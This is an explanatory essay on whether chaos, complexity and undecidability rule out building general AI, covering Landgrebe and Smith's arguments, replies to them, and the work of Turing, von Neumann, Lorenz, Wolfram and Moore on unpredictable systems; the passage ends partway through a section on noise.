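# Do Chaos and Unpredictability Rule Out Building Advanced AI?

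## The argument and the terms it uses

The complexity argument against artificial intelligence holds that engineers will never build a machine with the general abilities of a human being, because minds, or the world they have to act in, are too unpredictable. It usually targets artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the range of tasks people do. It draws on chaos theory, which studies how tiny differences grow into large ones, and on complexity science, which studies systems of many interacting parts. The argument does not rely on a soul or anything else outside physics. Landgrebe and Smith, an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher, have worked out the fullest version. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they describe their position as a form of strict materialism, and they grant that language models are effective programming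 tools so long as people review the output carefully.

Most of the mathematics is settled, and the disagreement is about what follows from it. Building a system, predicting what it will do and guaranteeing what it will do are different things. A carpenter can build a roulette wheel without being able to predict any spin, and can still guarantee that the ball will stop in one of its 37 pockets.

### Three forms of the claim

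According to the brain argument, the brain is too complex to model, so nobody can reproduce what it does. Landgrebe and Smith (2019) make a version of this argument about conversation in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They argue that AGI would have to emulate human dialogue, but there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue and so no program that implements one, which makes AGI impossible. In their 2026 paper, they argue more generally that computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so extra computing power doesn't help where nobody can construct an adequate model.

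The machine argument is that an AI complex enough to be intelligent would behave in ways its designers could not predict, and that nobody can design a system whose behavior they cannot predict.

According to the world argument, someone might build a clever machine, but it could not cope outside the laboratory. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, apply this even to machines with the intelligence of an insect. Any such machine would have to act among complex systems. Their example of such a system is a group of children in a playground, where patterns emerge and then change at any moment for an open-ended number of reasons.

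Each argument starts from "nobody can predict this" and ends at "nobody can build that". The step between them depends on the same assumption each time, the prediction premise, which is that making something that does a job requires a model that predicts, in detail, the complex system involved in the job. In the brain argument the builder must predict the brain, in the machine argument the builder must predict the machine, and in the world argument the machine must predict its surroundings. People who make these arguments casually tend to leave the premise unspoken, but Landgrebe and Smith state it in their 2021 paper. They write that to build an agent, engineers must define its functions and then specify how to realise them physically, and that "both steps require mathematical models".

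In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) replied to Landgrebe and Smith's 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that people build steam engines and computers without being able to analyse them completely. Landgrebe and Smith answer that an engineer needs to model only the engine's main function, not how heat dissipates in the boiler. This narrows their premise, so their argument about the brain depends on whether intelligence is a function that can be separated from the rest of the brain. They think it isn't, and point out that intoxication or partial damage is enough to impair the whole. Rapaport thinks that AGI only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability, since there is no generic brain to copy, whereas Landgrebe and Smith seem to be asking for something much closer to a copy of an individual.

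They also consider the objection that engineers often work by trial and error. They reply that if a device built that way works, then a mathematical model of it exists or someone can construct one, and that a trained neural network is itself an algorithm. That seems right, but if the model can come into existence along with the device, nobody needs to have it beforehand, and the premise no longer rules out finding a working system by search or training. To rule that out, they need a separate argument that no training data could be good enough.

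The premise is weakest in the machine argument, because there are already counterexamples. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, who are sceptical about machine creativity, hold that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable, yet companies have built them. The remaining point is about guarantees. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith as requiring self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. He responds that human drivers don't offer that reliability either, and that the number of serious accidents is a better test. Neither view of safety implies that self-driving cars can't be built.

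The premise of the world argument has real support. *General agents contain world models* (2025) includes a theorem implying that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where learning such a model is infeasible, the agent is not guaranteed to do well on long tasks and will have to keep learning as it goes. But the result applies to any agent, natural or artificial, and people have no accurate long-range model of the weather or the stock market either. Ruling out machines but not humans therefore requires adding some ability that only organisms have. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) proposes that organisms discover new uses for the objects around them, that nobody can list those uses in advance, and that no algorithm can therefore handle them. This may or may not be correct,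 but it does not depend on chaos.

### Non-linear, sensitive and chaotic

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule for how the state changes over time. For a pendulum, the state is its angle and speed, and the rule comes from Newton's laws. The systems discussed here are deterministic, meaning that the same state always leads to the same subsequent history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls this unique evolution. Determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict the history, because prediction depends on how well they know the starting state.

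A linear system responds in proportion. The encyclopedia's example is a stereo, where two turns of the knob add twice as much volume as one, until the knob goes too far and the sound distorts. From there the response is non-linear, meaning that effects are no longer proportional to causes. A non-linear system can still be predictable, though people often use "non-linear" as though it meant "unpredictable". The rule x → 2x(1 − x), for example, is non-linear because it contains an x² term. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.18, 0.295, 0.416, 0.486, 0.4996 and 0.4999997. Starting from 0.2, it also approaches one half, but faster. If the state is one half minus an error e, the next error is 2e², so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.0002 and then 0.00000008. Because errors shrink this way, a rough measurement is enough to forecast the system indefinitely.

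Computer engineers rely on non-linearity of that forgiving kind. A transistor passes almost no current until the voltage on its control terminal nears a threshold, and then the current rises steeply. Circuits use this steep rise to push a slightly wrong voltage back towards a clean 0 or 1, so small errors die out. Neural networks are also non-linear by design. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a non-linear function. Without that function, a hundred layers would be equivalent to one, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper cites the theorem that a network with a single layer of such units can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy if and only if the units' function is not a polynomial.

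A system is sensitive to initial conditions if tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones later. Sensitivity alone doesn't amount to chaos. Under the linear rule x → 1.1x, the gap between two starting points grows by a tenth at every step, but the values just keep getting bigger. Chaos is sustained sensitivity in a bounded system that follows a fixed rule. Its trajectories keep separating within a limited space, so they must repeatedly fold back over one another. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures the average rate of separation. Over a time t, a small difference grows by a factor of about e^(λt), so differences grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. For starting values between 0 and 1, the rule x → 2x(1 − x) settles to a fixed value, but it becomes chaotic if the 2 is replaced with a 4.

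### The doubling map

One of the simplest chaotic systems doubles a number between 0 and 1 and, if the result is 1 or more, drops the whole-number part. Mathematicians write this as x → 2x mod 1. Suppose the true starting value is 0.301 and someone measures it as 0.300.

| Step | Forecast, from 0.300 | Truth, from 0.301 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.002 |
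| 2 | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.264 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.528 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.056 | 0.744 |

The error doubles at each step until, at the eighth, the two values fall on opposite sides of the cut and the forecast is worthless. A much more precise measurement doesn't delay this by much. Fifty doublings multiply an error by 2^50, or about 1.13 × 10^15, so an initial error of 10^-15 fills the whole range in about 50 steps. With an instrument a thousand times more precise, the initial error is 10^-18 and this takes about 60 steps, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024.

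Doubling a binary fraction moves every digit one place to the left, and the rule then deletes any digit that crosses the binary point. A measurement accurate to fifty binary digits loses one digit per step. After fifty steps, none of the measured digits remain, and what the system does next depends on digits that nobody measured.

### How far ahead one can see

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let δ be the initial error and ε the tolerance, the largest error that the forecaster will accept. After a time t the error has grown to about δe^(λt), and the forecast stops being useful when this reaches ε. Setting δe^(λt) = ε, dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives λt = ln(ε/δ), and so

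t ≈ (1/λ) ln(ε/δ)

This t is the predictability horizon. In the doubling map, differences double at each step, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.693. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) gives the same value. With δ = 10^-15 and a tolerance of 1, which is the map's whole range, the logarithm is 34.5 and the horizon is 49.8 steps. With a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 43 steps. Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, multiplying the precision by a given factor only adds a fixed number of steps.

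*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports an experiment with a different chaotic rule, x → x² − 1.9, at one step per second. With an error of one ångström (10^-10 metres) in the starting position, the forecast held for 49 seconds. Measuring that position a million times more accurately extended this to 74 seconds. These two results give an exponent of about 0.55 per second. With that value, the formula predicts that an error of 10^-35 metres, roughly the smallest length with any physical meaning, would make the horizon about 3.1 times as long as the original. In the experiment it was 3.14 times as long. Even an AI with perfect instruments would face this limit, at least if it were trying to forecast the exact position.

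Some features of a chaotic system can be predicted even when its exact path can't. In that experiment, even a crude measurement can establish that the value always stays between −2 and 2. In the doubling map, about half of the values in a long run fall below one half for almost every starting point. For many purposes, predicting this kind of general behavior is enough.

*Predictability*, a review of the subject, calls the formula too naive for any realistic system. The exponent is an average, but real errors grow unevenly, and its definition assumes infinitesimally small errors, whereas forecasters deal with finite ones. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos* (2025) describes as conventional the rule of thumb that forecasts stop being meaningful after two or three Lyapunov times, a Lyapunov time being 1/λ. By the formula, this is right when the measurement error is between about a seventh and a twentieth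 of the tolerance. The rule does not always hold, since the fifty steps above come to nearly 35 Lyapunov times.

### Complex systems and computers

The doubling map is chaotic but very simple, so a system can be chaotic without being complex. A complex system has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to derive from the rules for the parts. There is no agreed list of further features. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions interdependence, feedback and adaptation, among others, and notes that the defining features vary by field. Landgrebe and Smith use a stricter definition with seven properties, one of which is chaos. They contrast complex systems with logic systems, such as engineered devices, whose behaviour one can predict from explicit equations and logic. By their definition, a neural network with 175 billion parameters is complicated but still a logic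 system.

Rapaport complains that their book comes close to defining complex systems as those nobody can predictively model. If he is right, "nobody can model complex systems" is true by definition, and their argument needs evidence that thinking, as opposed to the brain tissue that does it, is complex in this sense.

The other side of the comparison is the computer, whose standard mathematical model is the Turing machine, described by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1936. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The table determines what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the symbol under the head and the machine's current internal state. A universal Turing machine reads another machine's table from its own tape and carries out those instructions, as a laptop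 does with a program. A system is Turing-equivalent if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, as an ordinary computer could if its memory were unlimited.

A Turing machine is a dynamical system with a state and a fixed rule, and each step is trivial to predict. Its long-run behaviour can still be unpredictable, since Turing proved that no single method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

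The critics disagree about where computers fall short. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman hold that no Turing-equivalent system can fully attain AGI, even with a robot body. Landgrebe and Smith claim instead that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and initial conditions that describe a brain's dynamics. They do not say that the dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody had the equations, so a proof that computers can simulate any physical system whose description they receive would not refute their claim.

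## From 1948: Turing, von Neumann and Lorenz on systems that surprise their makers

Unpredictable systems troubled some founders of computing and chaos theory before critics used such systems to argue against AI. In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann suspected that some objects are easier to build than to describe. In 1950 Turing proposed making an intelligent machine whose teacher would not understand it. In 1961 a weather simulation surprised the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, although he had chosen all its rules. These cases bear on the prediction premise.

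### Easier to build than to describe

Von Neumann's lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, which he gave in Pasadena in September 1948, started from a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They had proved that a network of simplified neurons can carry out any behaviour that somebody can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. A sceptic therefore cannot give such a description of something that no such network could do.

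Von Neumann thought the hard part of vision might be describing it. It is easy to describe how an eye could recognise a triangle with straight sides, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, gaps in the outline, or only shading to mark the interior, and each case lengthens the description. Triangles are also only a tiny part of what people can see as alike. He concluded that the wiring of the visual brain might itself be the simplest definition of visual likeness. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited as part of *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he estimated that this wiring has roughly two billion switching elements.

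He also said, more generally, that it is easier to describe a simple object and predict its properties than to build it, but harder to say what a very complicated object can do than to build it.

If von Neumann is right, the prediction premise fails for exactly the systems that critics apply it to. Somebody with the wiring diagram of a visual brain could build one without ever having a full account of its behaviour. But the diagram would be hard to get, because a designer couldn't use the obvious method of writing down what the system should do and translating that into a network. The builder would have to copy an existing brain or find a suitable network by some kind of search.

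The logical support for his suggestion is weaker than he implied. He said he was twisting one of Kurt Gödel's theorems a little. Burks could not work out which theorem he meant and wrote to Gödel, who guessed it was the theorem that nobody can define truth for a language within that same language. This theorem shows that describing a mechanism can require more abstract concepts than the mechanism itself does, but, as Gödel pointed out, it implies nothing about the description's length. Gödel thought the universal Turing machine made a better case. No procedure predicts its behaviour for every program, so a complete description would have to list every instance.

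Trautteur (1972), in *Prediction, Complexity and Randomness*, made the idea precise enough for proofs. He counted one machine as predicting another if it prints the same stretch of output in fewer operations, and asked which machines have no predictor simpler than themselves. He found no threshold of the kind von Neumann's remark suggests, above which every machine is harder to describe than to build. Machines with simpler predictors and machines without them both occur at arbitrarily high levels of complexity. So a brain's great complexity does not settle whether a simpler machine could predict it.

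Some of von Neumann's remarks support the other side. He thought it unlikely that engineers could build automata much more complex than those of 1948 without "a very advanced and subtle theory of automata and information", and inconceivable that they could build anything as complex as the human nervous system without one. The largest machines he knew had about 20,000 switching elements, while a brain has some ten billion neurons. He worried about reliability. A computer might perform a billion steps in sequence, and he estimated that in nearly 30 per cent of them a single error could spoil the whole result. Ordinary processors now contain billions of switches, in large part because their components are far more reliable than vacuum tubes. In any case, the theory he wanted would have explained how to keep a large machine working despite faults, not how to predict everything it would do.

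### A machine its teacher does not understand

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed searching for an intelligent machine. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He also wanted to allow for a machine that works although its makers cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used "a method which is largely experimental".

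Turing guessed that a program able to play the imitation game well would need about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, even if they discarded nothing. He therefore suggested writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and teaching it. If it learned badly, the experimenter would change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

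This method needs a way to judge behaviour, but not a model of the adult mind it is meant to produce. Turing accepted that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He also accepted that a process a machine has learned does not guarantee its result. When he wrote this, the method was only a plan. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he said his teaching methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

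Harnad, a cognitive scientist who annotated the paper passage by passage, distinguishes building AI from explaining human thinking. A device that works for reasons nobody knows would achieve the first goal but not the second, because it would leave thinking unexplained. Much of the prediction premise's plausibility comes from the second goal, which requires producing a model of the mind.

Turing also answered an older objection. In 1843 Ada Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, could do only what people know how to order it to do. One version of this objection is that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", usually because he had calculated too hastily what to expect. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken idea that anybody who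 knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Even a simple machine that isn't chaotic can surprise someone who has not worked out everything it will do.

Turing's best example comes later in the paper, where he discusses whether people follow laws of behaviour. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Trying every possible number would take more than 600 million years at that speed. Yet the program was fixed, and he could get any answer by running it.

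Failing to find a system's rules is therefore weak evidence that it has none, and someone may have built a system that outsiders cannot predict. But Turing's program also helps Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that nobody can obtain the equations that describe a brain. It shows how hard it can be to recover even a short rule from behaviour alone. The example is no help to a person who hopes to copy a particular mind by watching it.

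### The electron and the avalanche

Turing knew about what is now called sensitivity to initial conditions. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had held that someone with complete knowledge of the universe at one moment could predict all its later states. Turing observed that small errors in that knowledge could have overwhelming effects. Moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

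Turing claimed that digital computers are free of this sensitivity to small errors. He classed them as discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example was a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second. If the wheel stops slightly out of place, it is still in one of its three positions, and the next click starts from there. He admitted that no real machine is perfectly discrete, because everything moves continuously. Even so, he wrote, if we know the state of a real machine of this type reasonably accurately at one moment, we can know it reasonably accurately any number of steps later.

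A critic could use this contrast against Turing. The nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, and a small error in the information about the size of an impulse arriving at a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it, so the critic could argue that no discrete machine can mimic the nervous system. Turing accepted the premise but denied that an interrogator could exploit the difference. He argued from a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which calculated with rotating disks.

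Suppose the interrogator asks a differential analyser for the value of π. A digital computer can't predict the analyser's exact answer, because that depends on small physical disturbances. But the computer can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Its answers scatter around the right value much as the analyser's do, so the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart.

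The computer in this example imitates analysers in general, so it only has to get the spread of answers right. That takes far less knowledge than predicting the next answer of one particular analyser. The brain argument needs a reason why intelligence should require the harder task, and sensitivity to small errors is not one. The example doesn't show whether anybody can find the right probabilities when the answers are whole conversations. Five numbers and five probabilities are easy to write down, whereas a good reply in a conversation depends on everything that came before it. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model dialogue denies that anybody can find those probabilities, so it would have to rest on something other than the nervous system's continuity.

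### Lorenz's rerun

Lorenz simulated weather on a Royal McBee LGP-30, a desk-sized computer that weighed some 800 pounds, according to Quanta Magazine (2019). His programmers were Margaret Hamilton and later Ellen Fetter. In 1961 he wanted to repeat part of a run. According to the American Physical Society (APS), he started midway, typing in the numbers from an earlier printout, and went for coffee. When he came back an hour later, the new weather had diverged from the old so quickly that all resemblance disappeared within a few simulated months.

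Lorenz first suspected a failed vacuum tube, but the machine was working properly. Its memory had held .506127, and he had typed .506, an error of about one part in four thousand. *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics* (2022) credits him with not dismissing the result as a quirk of the computer or of his particular model.

Two years later Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, published a much smaller example. He took it from the work of another meteorologist, Barry Saltzman, on a layer of fluid that is warmer below than above. With the constants Lorenz chose, the equations are

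dX/dt = −10X + 10Y

dY/dt = −XZ + 28X − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X stands for the intensity of the circulation, Y for the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z for how far the temperature departs from an even gradient between bottom and top. The products XZ and XY make the system non-linear. Lorenz started the system almost at rest and advanced it in small steps, each taking about a second to compute. By step 85 the fluid was close to a steady circulation. Its oscillations around that state slowly grew until about step 1,650, after which the circulation kept reversing direction at irregular intervals. The values stayed within fixed bounds and never settled into a cycle.

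Lorenz also had a general argument for why such a system must be sensitive to small differences in its state. A system that stays within bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If nearby states stayed close together, the system would then repeat its history, at least approximately. If it never does, some nearly identical states must lead to very different futures. He concluded that if the atmosphere behaves like this, no method can forecast the sufficiently distant future without exact knowledge of the present. The limit comes from measurement, so it holds even if the laws are deterministic and the forecaster knows them perfectly.

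His own program illustrates this, since he had every equation and every constant. The doubling map is an even clearer example. McCauley points out in *Nonintegrability, chaos, and complexity* that it has an exact formula for any number of steps, x_n = 2^n x_0 mod 1. The formula is as good as a model can be, yet it does not extend the forecast by a single step, so an adequate model does not guarantee prediction.

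Lorenz also found some predictability in the system, because the height of each peak in Z almost exactly determined the height of the next. He idealised the relation as a rule in which a number M between 0 and 1 becomes 2M if it is below one half and 2 − 2M if it is above. An error doubles at every peak, as in the doubling map, so forecasts soon fail. But he noted that an investigator who had never seen the equations could build a working short-range forecasting scheme from the recorded peaks alone. This case is evidence against the claim that prediction is impossible without the governing equations.

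Lorenz did not say how far ahead the weather can be predicted, and his results left open a limit of "a few days or a few centuries". He proposed finding out by running a realistic model twice from nearly identical starting points and watching the runs diverge. Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* notes that the title of his paper excited nobody, and that the word "chaos" does not appear in it. The butterfly image dates from 1972, when Lorenz gave a talk whose title asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. According to *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026), the session's convener, Philip Merilees, supplied that title, and Lorenz himself had used a sea gull.

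Lorenz's simulation is a clear but limited counterexample to the claim that nobody can design a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. He and his programmers designed it, and its behaviour surprised them. But nobody needed it to do a job, so it doesn't show that builders can make an unpredictable system that meets a specification.

### Was Turing right about discrete machines?

The LGP-30 was a discrete-state machine, and Lorenz restarted it with reasonably accurate knowledge of its state. By Turing's account, he should then have known with reasonable accuracy what it would do next, but he did not.

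A small calculation with whole numbers shows why. Each step doubles a number below 1,001 and subtracts 1,001 if the result is 1,001 or more. One run starts from 300 and another from 301, which differ only in their last binary digit.

| Step | From 300 | From 301 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 301 | 1 |
| 3 | 398 | 406 | 8 |
| 6 | 181 | 245 | 64 |
| 9 | 447 | 959 | 512 |

The machine makes no rounding errors here and every state is definite, yet a change in one digit grows to half the range in nine steps. Von Neumann had recognized the problem in 1948. Writing a number in digits is efficient, because twenty binary digits can express numbers up to about a million, but one wrong digit can ruin the result. He noted that nerves appear to signal a quantity by how often they fire, so a missed pulse hardly matters.

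Turing's claim is true of physical disturbances, because the circuits correct slightly wrong voltages, but it is false if "reasonably accurate" means having most of the digits right. His own Manchester program, for example, would have been easy to predict from a few replies if similar inputs had always led to similar outputs.

Digital machines do give exactly the same results each time they repeat a calculation from the same starting point. Starting from 300, the calculation above reaches 447 at the ninth step every time. It also returns to 300 after sixty steps and then repeats the same sequence. Lorenz pointed out that any bounded calculation with a fixed number of digits must eventually repeat, so strictly speaking his own solutions were periodic. He added that this makes no practical difference when a machine has far more possible states than it will ever take steps. Turing estimated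 that the Manchester computer had about 2^165,000 possible states.

Exact repetition matters more to an engineer than the cycles do. An engineer can save a program's state, rerun a failure as often as necessary, change one thing and see what happens, or copy the whole system. Nobody can do any of this with the weather or a living brain. Deliberate randomness need not prevent exact repetition. Turing noted that a program can get much the same effect by taking its choices from the digits of π. Those choices will be the same each time the program is rerun.

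The repetition requires the same inputs, however. Turing claimed that one can predict a discrete machine if one knows both its initial state and its input signals. A machine that talks to people gets its inputs from them, and one different word may change what it does next. An engineer can replay yesterday's conversation exactly, but cannot work out from the machine's exact state what somebody will type into it tomorrow.

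## From 1984: proofs of unpredictability, and why they apply to ordinary computers

Lorenz's rerun went wrong because he restarted his weather simulation from a slightly inaccurate number. For some systems, no general method can determine what eventually happens, even from exact knowledge of the rule and the starting state. Turing proved this for computer programs in 1936, and in 1984 the physicist Stephen Wolfram began arguing that many physical systems have the same property. Ordinary computers have it too, so it doesn't make a machine impossible to build, although it looks like stronger support for the complexity argument than chaos is, because better instruments can't remove it.

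### The halting proof

Some programs finish and others never do. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 stops, while a program that searches for the last digit of π runs forever. The halting problem is to find one method that can take any program, together with any input, and determine in a finite time whether the program will stop. Turing proved that no such method exists. The proof, which Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) also explains, starts by assuming the opposite:

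1. Suppose the method exists, and write it as a program H. Given any program and any input, H prints either "stops" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
2. Write a new program D, which takes the text of a program as its input. D uses H to find out what that program would do if its input were its own text. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
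3. Now run D on its own text. If H prints "stops", D loops forever, so H is wrong. If H prints "runs forever", D stops, so H is wrong again.
4. Either way H is wrong about D, which contradicts the first step. So H cannot exist.

The proof shows that every proposed method fails on some program. No single program makes every method fail, because either always answering "stops" or always answering "runs forever" is correct for that program, though the difficulty is knowing which.

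Even D can be predictable. Suppose instead that H never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. Either answer about D would be wrong, so H gives none, and D waits for it forever. Anyone who knows that H makes no mistakes can therefore work out that D never stops, although H will never print that answer.

Rice's theorem extends the result from stopping to almost everything else a program might do. If a property depends on what a program computes rather than how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no general method can determine which programs have it. For example, suppose a method could determine whether any given program ever prints a forbidden word. We could then find out whether a program P stops on some input by writing a program Q that runs P on that input, discards whatever P prints, and then prints the forbidden word. Q prints the word if and only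 if P stops, so the word-checking method would solve the halting problem. By contrast, anyone can check whether a program is more than 100 lines long, because that is a property of its text.

### Systems without shortcuts

The previous section's whole-number rule doubles a number below 1,001 and subtracts 1,001 if necessary. If the starting number is 300, a few multiplications give the value after a million steps. The sequence repeats every 60 steps, and a million is 40 more than a multiple of 60, so the value is the remainder when 300 × 2^40 is divided by 1,001. Since 2^10 leaves a remainder of 23, 2^20 leaves 529 and 2^40 leaves 562, the value is 432. This shortcut works even though a small difference in the starting number would grow quickly.

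Much of theoretical physics consists of finding shortcuts like this. In 1984 Wolfram suggested, in *Computer Software in Science and Mathematics*, that some complicated systems may have no shortcut, so that simulation is the only way to predict them. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), he argued that a shortcut must use a more sophisticated computation than the system itself carries out. If the system can act as a universal computer, no computation is more sophisticated, so no general shortcut exists. Wolfram called this computational irreducibility. Predicting such a system takes as much work as running it.

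His main examples were cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Some rules produce repeating patterns, so the work needed to find a cell's value after t steps grows only with the number of binary digits in t. For a rule that can carry out any computation, the work grows with t itself, so finding a cell's value after a million steps takes roughly a million units of work instead of 20.

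Wolfram had good grounds for saying that universal computers are irreducible. He also claimed that irreducibility is common in nature, which he called the thesis of his paper. Gorard later proved in *The Slowdown Theorem* (2018) that irreducibility can occur in a class of idealised physical systems in which a Turing machine uses the results of a physical experiment. The proof does not show how common irreducibility is in other systems. Wolfram expected most chaotic systems to be irreducible, but the doubling map is chaotic and has an exact formula for any number of steps, so chaos does not guarantee irreducibility.

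Irreducibility limits how well engineers can predict a system without running it, but they can usually run it. It also limits how far the number of operations can be reduced, though a faster computer can perform the same operations sooner. Wolfram also accepted that some questions about an irreducible system take much less work to answer. A programmer can prove that a sorting program always leaves a list in order without working out what it does to any particular list.

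### A particle that computes

Cellular automata are abstract and can have an unlimited number of cells, but Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that a single moving particle can be as unpredictable as a Turing machine.

Moore began by observing that ordinary chaos is quite simple. Because the doubling map only shifts binary digits to the left, a forecaster who wants the first digit after a thousand steps can look up the 1,001st digit of the starting value. Measuring that digit may be impossible, but a forecaster who has it doesn't need to calculate anything. General questions, such as which starting values produce repeating paths, are also easy to answer.

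To get something harder, he took a point in a square and wrote the binary digits of its two coordinates as one sequence, with one coordinate running left from a central dot and the other running right. He then defined a rule that replaces a few digits around the dot and shifts the whole sequence left or right, with both the replacement and the shift depending on the original digits. In one of his examples, if the digits around the dot are 1.10, the rule changes them to 0.11 and shifts everything one place to the left. The replacement turns …0001.1000… into …0000.1100…, and the shift turns it back into …0001.1000…, so this point never moves. Many other starting points follow very irregular paths.

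A rule like this can imitate any Turing machine. Moore wrote the machine's internal state next to the dot and the contents of its tape on either side. Applying the rule once then changes the state, replaces a symbol and moves along the tape. The machine stops if and only if the point enters a certain region of the square. Since no general method can determine whether a Turing machine stops, none can determine whether a point will ever enter that region, even given the point's exact coordinates.

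Moore then described how a particle could follow the rule physically, by bouncing between a finite number of curved mirrors that spread its possible paths apart or squeeze them together. Using Rice's theorem, he argued that almost every question about the particle's long-term motion is undecidable, including whether its path repeats and whether the system is chaotic. In his simulations of the example above, nearby paths separated more slowly than exponentially, so by the usual measure the system was less chaotic than the doubling map, although systems of this type are much harder to predict in general. According to the newsletter arxiviq, Miranda and Ramos have since proved in *Classical billiards can compute* that a particle bouncing around a flat, two-dimensional table can also compute.

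People designed these systems to be undecidable. McCauley noted that nobody knew whether fluid turbulence or the motion of three bodies under gravity was also undecidable.

### Fluids that compute

In 2021 the mathematician Eva Miranda and three colleagues designed a steady flow of an idealised fluid that can imitate any Turing machine. In Quanta Magazine's illustration of the result, a rubber duck's starting position encodes a program and its data, and the current carries the duck into a certain region if and only if the program stops. No general method can therefore determine whether the duck will get there. The flow takes place in a curved three-dimensional space that the mathematicians chose for the purpose, so nobody could reproduce it in a tank.

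Their fluid also had no viscosity, the internal friction of real fluids. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021) shows that a viscous fluid that starts out with the same motion imitates only a finite number of the Turing machine's steps.

Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025) got round this problem in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*. In the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe viscous fluids, friction enters through the term νΔX, where ν is the viscosity, X is the flow and Δ measures, roughly, how the flow at a point differs from the flow around it. They constructed steady flows for which ΔX is zero everywhere, so friction has no effect, however large ν is, and the fluid can go on computing indefinitely. To do this they had to change the geometry of the space, and the change is generally not small. Their theorem shows that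 viscosity does not rule out undecidable flows, but not that water in a pipe or air in the atmosphere has them.

Part of the motivation for this work was a proposal by the mathematician Terence Tao that a fluid able to compute might be programmed to "blow up", meaning that its equations would give infinite values after a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated proof, with a computer-checkable version, that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up. This settles the question Tao was trying to answer, but it does not show that ordinary fluids are Turing-equivalent, because blowing up and computing are different properties.

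### What a little noise does

Moore's particle must start from a position with infinitely many digits, because those digits are its tape. A random disturbance of about a thousandth of the square's width would scramble every binary digit after roughly the tenth. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, proved results about how such disturbances affect long-run prediction.

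Braverman and colleagues considered systems that stay within a bounded region and follow a computable rule. At each step, the state moves to where the rule sends it and then jumps to a random point within a small distance ε. They asked about the system's long-run statistics, such as how much time it spends in each part of the region. In an ordinary chaotic system these are often easy to estimate. They note that forecasters may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday, but can give a fairly accurate distribution of temperatures for 1 September next year. Without the random jumps, however, there are simple systems for which nobody can compute even the statistics, which they call "Turing chaos". *How to lose at Monte Carlo* (2019) presents one such system.

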